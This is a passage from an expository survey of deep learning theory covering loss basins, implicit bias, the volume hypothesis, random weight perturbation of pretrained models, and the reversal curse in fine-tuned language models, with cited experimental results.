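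Later in training, the batch size mattered most. After 20,480 updates, batches of 7.8 million tokens had led to a lower loss and a narrower basin than batches of 0.49 million. They had also used 16 times as much text, and small batches made faster progress per token. Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off between depth and width with a formula from statistical physics. The probability that a run ends up in a given basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

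F = L(θ*) + (τ/2) log det H

The first term is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the basin's curvatures. The noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Suppose a deep basin has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a wide basin has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. At τ = 0.1, the wide basin has a probability of about 79 per cent despite its higher loss, but at τ = 0.01 the deep basin has a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. The formula assumes that learning rates are tiny, that every minimum curves upwards in all directions, and that the run has had enough time to move between basins.

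The prediction that equal reductions in τ have the same effect on the loss held up well. Zhou and colleagues tested three changes that reduce τ equally. They divided the learning rate by 16 in one run, multiplied the batch size by 16 in another, and in a third divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. The loss curves were nearly identical. Starting with small batches and enlarging them late also gave almost the same final loss as using large batches throughout, and used about a quarter as much text.

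A different picture would predict the same curves. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the landscape to a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. It proves that, for a loss of this shape and a small enough learning rate, SGD stays close to a path along the river while noise pushes it up the walls. In the simplest case, each steep direction adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, where σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. This amount doesn't depend on how steep the wall is, because noise moves the weights a shorter distance from the river when the wall is steeper.

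This explains why developers often hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it at the end. The weights progress along the river during the constant phase and sink to the valley floor during the final phase. Since the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, the extra loss again depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. The matching loss curves therefore cannot show whether less noise moves a run into a deeper basin or lowers it within the same valley. The difference in width that Zhou and colleagues observed gives some support to their account, because sinking to the floor of a valley with fixed curvature would not make the valley narrower.

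### The same loss with or without new features

A falling loss also doesn't show how much the network's weights have changed. In the two-weight network, a run from (10, 0) with small enough steps ends near (10, 0.1), so b changes by 0.1 and a hardly moves. A run from (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), with both weights ten times as large. Both runs start with a loss of about 0.5 and end with the same function.

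Researchers call the first kind of training lazy. The weights move so little that one can replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting point:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel then determines how training on one input changes the output on another. It is the dot product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, at the two inputs:

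K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

For the two-weight network this is (a² + b²)xx′. The factor a² + b² rises from 100 to 100.01 in the lazy run, so one could calculate the whole course of training from the starting weights. In the other run it rises from 0.02 to 2, so the approximation fails.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), who used a larger network. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights have to grow to compensate, and its hidden units turn towards the directions the three target units respond to. When the output is multiplied by 30, the loss also drops, but the weights barely move. The first case is feature learning, in which training changes how the hidden units respond to an input.

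Training a very wide network is lazy if the size of the last layer's weights shrinks as one over the square root of the width, but the network learns features if it shrinks as one over the width. Lazy networks often need more data because they cannot adapt their hidden units to the task's structure. Even so, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy. A loss curve alone therefore cannot show whether a network has built new internal features or made small adjustments to existing ones.

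### What a mechanics of learning would explain

Simon and colleagues think these results belong to an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to the branches of physics that predict pressure or temperature without following every particle. They give five lines of evidence, each of which still has gaps.

| Line of evidence | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable models | Linear networks that start from small weights learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solvable model that is nonlinear in both data and weights |
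| Limits | Infinite width separates lazy training from feature learning | Whether real networks are approximations to infinite ones |
| Empirical laws | Test loss falls as a power of the computation, data and parameters used | Predicting the exponents in advance |
| Theories of training settings | A learning rate tuned on a narrow network can carry over to a wide one | Why this works so well at practical widths |
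| Universal behaviour | Different image generators make nearly identical pictures from the same noise | How far the similarity extends and how to measure it |

The first row follows from a short calculation. Two separate copies of the two-weight network have target slopes of 4 and 1, and both start with equal weights whose product is 0.001. With very small steps, each copy gets halfway to its target slope s in time ln(s/0.001 − 1)/(2s), which is about 1.04 for the first and 3.45 for the second. The total loss therefore falls in two stages, which can be predicted from the equations without knowing what the slopes represent.

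The theory is meant to predict averages like the loss, the sharpness and the best learning rate. Simon and colleagues say it would be too low-level to explain meaning on its own, so they leave that to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside trained networks. They liken learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They are partly advocates for this line of research. Their co-author Jeremy Cohen, for example, also co-wrote the edge-of-stability and central-flow papers. They acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why sharpness tends to rise or say exactly what kind of simplicity training favours.

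### A revision of the optimisation view

The central flow still moves only because the loss has a gradient. If ∇L were zero, σ² would also be zero, the sharpness penalty would vanish and the weights would not move. Any tendency towards flatness is a side effect of descending the loss in steps of finite size. The new picture therefore revises the optimisation view rather than replacing it. Gradient descent minimises the loss under a constraint that nobody programmed, and it may never reach a minimum.

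This barely affects the process claim, that weight updates are optimisation and not reasoning. Self-stabilisation comes from third derivatives of the loss, as the toy valley shows, and it involves no weighing of evidence for one set of weights against another, even though it resembles the correction of mistakes.

The explanation claim already had to include the starting weights, whose scale can also determine whether the network learns features at all. It must now include the learning rate and the batch size, because each can change which network training produces on a given landscape. For the full-batch methods that Cohen, Damian and colleagues studied, a single equation now describes much of the learning rate's effect. They leave as an open problem the corresponding equation for random batches, which developers use to train language models.

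## Whether gradient descent decides which solution is found

A network can fit its training data perfectly and learn nothing that helps with new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on the photographs in CIFAR-10, first with the real labels and then with random ones. Because random labels are unrelated to the pictures, a network can fit them only by memorising. The networks fit them with the same settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

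| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

None of these runs used random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, two standard measures against memorisation. Adding both raised the Inception network's test accuracy on real labels to 89.1 per cent, but most of its ability to generalise had another source. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

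A low training loss therefore cannot explain why a network generalises. The shape of the landscape still could, because changing the labels also changes the landscape. Huang and colleagues presented a harder case in 2020. They trained "poisoned" networks that fitted the training data but did badly on new data, because part of their training rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. Good and poisoned networks both have a low loss on the same landscape, yet ordinary training ends at the good ones.

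### Double descent and older theory

Classical learning theory starts from a network's capacity, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that when capacity is finite, a single bound on the gap between training error and error on new data covers every function the network can compute. The bound is tighter when capacity is smaller, but it is too loose to be useful for a network that can fit random labels on its whole training set.

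The same theory led people to expect that a network would overfit beyond some best size. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a different pattern, which Belkin and colleagues found and called double descent. As a network grows, its test error falls, then rises as the network approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

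Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-standing theory can account for both findings. One result of the kind Wilson has in mind gives every function h a probability P(h) before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. The number of parameters does not appear. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If training ends at a function with P(h) = 2^−1000, its error on new data is at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. But there are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so functions that fit a typical random labelling share a probability of only about 10^−50,000. For them the last term is 1.07, and a limit above 100 per cent excludes nothing. One formula thus covers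 a network that generalises and a network of the same size that has memorised. It also allows a second descent, provided that larger networks tend to end at functions with a higher P(h).

P is usually chosen to favour simple functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think such explanations often draw more from the word "simplicity" than they have justified. Classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. Newer accounts apply the word to some property of the individual trained network, such as small weights, without a theorem that connects that property to good generalisation. The formula above is a theorem about individual functions, but it holds for any P, including one that favours bizarre functions. It leaves open why training ends at functions that are simple in the chosen sense, and why such functions suit photographs or language. The second question is about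 the world, so no fact about the search could answer it.

### The implicit bias of gradient descent

One answer is that gradient descent itself determines which solution is found. For least squares, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). For a new input of (1, 0), these three solutions give 1, 5 and 0.

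The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so every update moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). A run from (0, 0) can only reach points of the form (t, 2t), and the only one that fits the data is (1, 2). This is also the solution with the smallest norm, or distance from the origin. A run from (4, −2) moves in the same direction and ends at (5, 0).

With more examples, each update is a weighted sum of the inputs. Any other solution differs from the one that training finds by a vector v at right angles to all the inputs, because v must leave every training output unchanged. By Pythagoras,

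‖w* + v − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v‖²

where w₀ is the start and w* the end of the run. So w* is the solution closest to the start, and if the start is zero it is the solution with the smallest norm. Extra inputs can never increase the smallest norm that fits the data, since their weights could stay at zero. This offers one route to the second descent.

The loss is the same at (1, 2) and (5, 0), so the bias towards (1, 2) comes from the update rule and the starting point. It also depends on the architecture. If each coefficient is a product of two weights, as in the two-weight network, and all four weights start at 0.01, training on the same example with very small steps ends at coefficients of about (0.016, 2.492), so the first input has almost no effect on the output. If one weight in each pair starts at 10 and the other at 0, training ends at about (1.00, 2.00) again. Vardi reports a similar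 switch in classification, where small starting weights in such networks favour solutions that use few inputs and large ones favour solutions with a small norm.

Soudry and colleagues proved that when a classifier draws a straight boundary between two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from its nearest examples. Known theorems link large margins to good generalisation. Convergence can be extremely slow, because the gap to the largest-margin boundary shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of updates.

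The results are weaker for deeper nonlinear networks. In networks where scaling all the weights scales the output by a power of the same factor, training tends towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, but that point may not even be a local optimum. This result does not cover residual networks, and Vardi wrote that their implicit bias was not well understood.

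### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed a different answer in 2022. Under the volume hypothesis, parameter settings that generalise well fill most of the low-loss region, so almost any method that reaches a low loss will find one.

Counting shows how this could happen. If each weight in a network can be only +1 or −1, and a function requires particular values for 20 weights but allows any values for the rest, then one in 2^20 settings, or about one in a million, computes it. For a function that requires 40 particular values, the share is about a million times smaller. Randomly chosen weights would therefore be more likely to compute a function that needs few exact values. The share of settings that compute a function could serve as P(h) in the formula above.

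In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) think this bias towards simple functions is the real explanation and that volume is a consequence of it. They write that volume as a basic principle is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a region generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

If implicit bias decides which solution training finds, an explanation of that solution has to include the update rule and the path from the starting weights. If volume in weight space decides, the choice of search method matters little, because the architecture determines how much of that space each function occupies and the data determine which functions still fit. Gradient descent is then mainly a fast way to reach the low-loss region.

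### Guessing the weights

The most direct test is to remove gradient descent. In a method called guess and check, a program draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until it does. This works only on tiny problems. If each random network had a 50% chance of getting each of 32 binary labels right, finding a perfect fit would take about four billion attempts.

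Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent on simple tasks, and that it generalised better with wider networks. But in 2024, Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent generalised better in experiments with two classes and at most 32 training examples, and that extra width helped gradient descent but not guess and check. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and normalised the loss.

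Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that either side can be right, depending on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to reproduce a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, so its entries depend on one another. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one and its first row is (1, 2), its second row must be a multiple of (1, 2). If the second row begins with 2, its other entry must be 4.

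As the layers get wider, the entries of a randomly drawn product become independent, so a guess that matches the three known entries carries no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that the accuracy of guess and check falls to chance level as the width grows, for activations such as tanh that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x). With normally distributed weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights does well at any width in a two-layer linear version of the problem.

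Unlike width, depth makes guessing work better. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so a guess that fits the measurements usually gets the rest right too. For linear networks and a hidden matrix of rank one, the probability that such a guess fails shrinks as one over the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth.

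The proofs give no practical threshold for how wide or deep a network must be, and the depth theorem rescales the random weights in a way the width theorem does not. The width theorem also fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit, so a stricter requirement at each width might make guessing work. The theorems do establish that no single answer is right for all architectures.

### More training data

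Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data also mattered, because Yang and colleagues (2026) had found support for the volume hypothesis with much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein used. They tested three networks with weights of +1 or −1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothing. Even the smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings, too many to find solutions by guessing, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. It changes a few weights at a time, and the more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to accept a move there. The size of this penalty for each combination gives an estimate of how many networks have it. The longest run took 645 hours.

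The table below shows the results for the smallest network. Its "random" columns give the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

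The gap shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. It mostly shrank for the other two networks too, although the deeper one's gap on MNIST grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Gradient descent stayed ahead in every comparison.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The trend is less clear in the error rates. On MNIST, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracy gap on MNIST may have shrunk partly because both methods were approaching 100 per cent.

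Gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage did not come from the noise of random batches. It is unknown whether any of this carries over to large networks with continuous weights and millions of examples.

### Measuring volumes around trained networks

Large networks require indirect tests. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with the probability Bayes' rule assigns to that function when the prior comes from random starting weights. They concluded that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler. Their conclusion concerns many separate runs, unlike the earlier result about a single run that bounces around a minimum. Pakman and colleagues object that it relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, which practical networks do not meet.

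In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose also say that training is probably not exact Bayesian sampling. Suppose a basin has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a broad prior, Bayes' rule would spread the weights ten times as widely in the gentle direction as in the steep one. Gradient descent from random starts shrinks the spread by a factor of exp(−100t) in the steep direction and exp(−t) in the gentle one, so the ratio grows without limit as training continues. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, but that training need not sample evenly inside it.

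To estimate a volume, Scherlis and Belrose move a trained network's weights in random directions until its outputs change by more than a set amount. In N dimensions, volume grows as the Nth power of the radius. For a network with 3.4 million parameters, a radius 1 per cent larger means a volume about 10^14,700 times as large, so a few rare directions dominate the average and a small sample usually misses them. They reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often. Even so, for Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of one in 10^360,000,000 that a network drawn from its distribution of starting weights would behave like the trained model.

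The hypothesis concerns relative volumes, so such a tiny number does not refute it. A poisoned CIFAR-10 network had a smaller volume than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts, but only late in training. Until about 30,000 updates, the poisoned network had the larger volume because it was learning more slowly.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of correct data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution to the 60-image problem too, but training on 60 images never reaches that solution. The network trained on all the images classifies 97.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for a network trained on 60.

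Volume could explain why. On the landscape of the small data set, the better solution occupied far less space than the one that training found. As Fan and colleagues added data, both volumes shrank, but the poor solution's shrank faster and then vanished, because it didn't fit the new images. Across the MNIST solutions, the largest distance one could move before the loss exceeded a threshold fell roughly as

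r ∝ D^−0.18

where D is the number of training examples. A thousandfold increase in data shortens this distance by a factor of about 3.6, and the volume falls by that factor raised to the power of the number of parameters.

This supports the idea that training finds large basins, but it contradicts the idea that large basins always generalise well, because the largest one found with 60 images generalises poorly. The data therefore explain much of the result, since they determine which large basins remain. The pattern did not always hold for arithmetic with remainders, where training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than others that also fitted. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of one kind can add up to more space than a few large ones, but they did not count the regions, so this defence remains untested.

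### Random changes to pretrained models

Nobody could find a language model by guessing its weights from scratch. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked whether guessing works once pretraining has done its part. They added small random numbers ε to all the weights θ of a pretrained model and measured how often its score s on a task rose by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

In Qwen2.5 models, this fraction rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others, so Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

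The training method RandOpt tries up to 5,000 random changes to a model, keeps the 50 changed models that score best on a small set of examples, and has them vote on each new question. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation for training. The comparison favoured RandOpt, because the reinforcement-learning models answered each question only once. They also improved when each could answer 50 times and take a vote over its answers.

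Some of the gains were superficial. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got 86.7 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems right. Of that total, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

RandOpt failed completely on models without pretraining, and a smaller experiment suggests this is because variety in the pretraining data creates the thicket. Gan and Isola used a simple network that continues curves and tested whether random changes to its weights could make it better at continuing straight lines. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on its predictions. After pretraining on waves, lines and other shapes, random changes produced many different continuations, some of them close to the right line. After pretraining only on lines, the network was already nearly perfect,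 so random changes brought no gain.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing any weights. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. They repeated this with different random numbers, kept the best 50 versions, and took a vote as in RandOpt.

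Small biases can matter because a model often gives different tokens similar probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, lowering the first token's score by 0.03 and raising the second's by 0.03 makes the second more likely. The model then writes a different token, and the rest of its solution may also differ.

The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on four reasoning tasks and one programming task, MBPP. The weight changes came from 5,000 candidates and the output biases from 1,000. The column for ordinary voting gives the accuracy when the unchanged model writes 50 answers with some randomness and the most common one is used.

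| Task | Single answer | Random weight changes | Ordinary voting | Random output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

With 5,000 candidates for both methods, the difference was within statistical noise for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did significantly better in three of the other six, and the output biases were never significantly worse on a reasoning task. Weaker models also needed the selection step. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at most 34.3 per cent on Countdown with ordinary voting, compared with 37.4 per cent with selected weight changes.

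Under the linear approximation that describes lazy training, a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits, which explains why the two methods resemble each other. For changes of the size used in the experiments, this approximation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the cases in which the model's preferred token changed. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can produce the gains without any specialists nearby in weight space. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. They do not deny that such specialists exist, but a higher score after random weight changes is no longer good evidence for them.

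Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a reading that keeps part of the original idea. They studied LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Most of what LoRA added to a model's internal signals was the same for every input. They then trained only one constant vector per layer, added regardless of the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 74.6 per cent with these vectors, 74.5 with LoRA and 62.0 with neither. They infer that the pretrained model already has the ability and that adaptation only pushes the model into a state where it uses that ability. If so, random weight changes would succeed when they happen to put the model in such a state.

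If so, random search should succeed more often where the target is wide. Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could rotate or rescale the trained vectors before a behaviour faded, then tried 300 random weight changes for each behaviour. The search found specialists for none of the narrowest quarter of targets and 17 per cent of the widest quarter. The trend fits their account, but the search still failed for most of the wide targets. The success of a constant vector also doesn't prove that the model already had an ability. In one test, training such vectors taught the model an arbitrary lookup table as well as LoRA did, and the model could not have learned that table in pretraining.

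Gröger and colleagues also adapted saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, constant vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could teach the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors managed only 7 or 8. Gradient-based fine-tuning can therefore build abilities that constant vectors cannot yet bring out. The search method may matter little for gains that guessing can match, but guessing works only near weights that gradient descent has already found.

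## Whether weight updates draw conclusions from the data

If updating a model's weights were a kind of reasoning, a model trained on some facts should also learn some of what follows from them. Researchers can test this by training a model on invented facts, which cannot have been in its earlier training data, and then asking about their consequences. In these tests, models learn some remote consequences but miss some obvious ones.

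### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then asked who directed it. One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another set of 30 always put the description first, with 30 wordings of each fact. A third set gave each fact in both orders, to help the models learn that such sentences work both ways round. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

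| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was given a description, training had not even made the correct name more likely than a random one. In one run, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name. Smaller GPT-3 models, a Llama model and a data set of 40,000 examples gave the same pattern. But models could reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

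Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

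Berglund and colleagues call the result a basic failure of logical deduction in training, with the reservation that a model trained to predict text might infer something and still not write it. However, people often state the same fact in both orders, so raising the probability of the reversed sentence would also improve the model's predictions. Harman's point that a sensible reasoner does not store every trivial consequence does not excuse the failure either, since the model also fails when asked directly. People find backward recall harder too, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark.

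### Why the gradient goes one way

A toy language model shows why the failure is natural for gradient descent. Its vocabulary is four names, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, and it reads one name and predicts the next. It has a score Θ(x, v) for each name v that could follow each name x, and turns the scores in a row into probabilities. After it reads x and the next name turns out to be y, one step on the cross-entropy loss is

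Θ(x, v) ← Θ(x, v) + η(1[v = y] − p(v | x))

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the name that followed and 0 for the others.

All the scores start at zero, so every name has a probability of 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, training on "Alice Bob" raises the score for Bob after Alice by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in Alice's row by 0.25. The probability of Bob after Alice rises to 0.475. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts Bob from Alice, which doesn't involve the scores in Bob's row. Those scores therefore don't change, and the probability of Alice after Bob is still 0.25.

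Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, extend this argument to models in which each word is a vector of numbers. The vectors of different words can overlap, so a change for one word can affect another. If the vectors are random and have enough entries, this effect is small. Zhu and colleagues prove that the training loss can then become arbitrarily low while the loss on a reversed pair stays high, even if every other pair appears in both orders in the training data. They also find a similar gap in chains of facts when they analyse a one-layer transformer. A model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate examples has difficulty going directly from A to C, although it can reach C by writing B first.

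A loss that treated both directions alike would create other problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly notes that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. The correct inverse depends on the relation, so working out what to add requires understanding the sentence.

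### Ways round the failure

Changing the training task greatly improves performance on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-word prediction but trained on each text a second time with the word order reversed, leaving chosen pieces such as names intact. This also greatly improved performance.

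A model may get more reversals right without having connected the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training in which a model fills in hidden words. On three sets of invented facts, a model that could use the words on both sides of a gap got between 60 and 100 per cent of reversals right. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets.

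Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal signals. The signals for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Given the difference between the signals for two facts, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The two could still be linked in a more complicated way, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns.

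Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got an ordinary language model to reverse facts without adding the reversed versions to its training data. Instead, they added sentences that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". For a one-layer transformer, they prove that this works through the implicit bias of gradient descent, which here favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when a matrix's rows depend on one another.

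A simplified version leaves out the relation words and uses a 2 × 2 table of scores, with a row for each name in the question and a column for each answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the score from Alice to Bob at 1. The table with the smallest nuclear norm then has zeros everywhere else, so Bob gives no cue for Alice. If identity sentences also set Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob at 1, only the score x from Bob to Alice remains open. The nuclear norm is

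√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The search for a small norm fills in the reverse link, much as three entries of a rank-one matrix determined the fourth in the experiments on matrix factorisation.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on 100 randomly paired couples. Adding the identity sentences raised its accuracy on reversals from zero to about 50 per cent. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. In the proof, the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions from the start, so the theory assumes that the connection between the two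 relations is already built into the model.

Gradient descent therefore does not have to produce the reversal curse. But the explanation for the improvement refers to the norm of a matrix, and the update rule never uses the fact that marriage is mutual, so training can produce a true conclusion without inferring it.

### The same facts in the input

In-context learning is a useful comparison because it can give the same model the same information without changing its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a data set or put the documents in the prompt, using an eighth of them when the set was very large, and then gave both versions the same multiple-choice questions.

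The model with the documents in its prompt answered almost all the reversed questions about the fictitious celebrities correctly. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had correctly completed some training sentence. The gap was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Models fine-tuned on the statements did better than chance, but models given the statements in the prompt did much better. Some of the fine-tuned models' success may have come from word association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" only because the words are associated,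 and the same association gives wrong answers for most other kinds of syllogism.

Their largest test used 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged as in the real world but with nonsense words for everything, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. In this test, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A text that says birds include eagles may also say that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are birds" easier to guess. Putting the training text in the prompt still gave better results on most questions. Both methods did poorly when the only fact in the training data about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

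The most successful method combined prompting with fine-tuning. The model first read the training documents in its prompt and wrote rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked several documents. Lampinen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this text and the original data, and it often did better than the model given the documents in its prompt. The model draws the conclusions while its weights are fixed, and the weight updates then store them.

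### Conclusions from scattered evidence

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document identified it. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each unknown place.

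When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, they assigned the right dish a probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They answered without a chain of thought or any training examples in the prompt.

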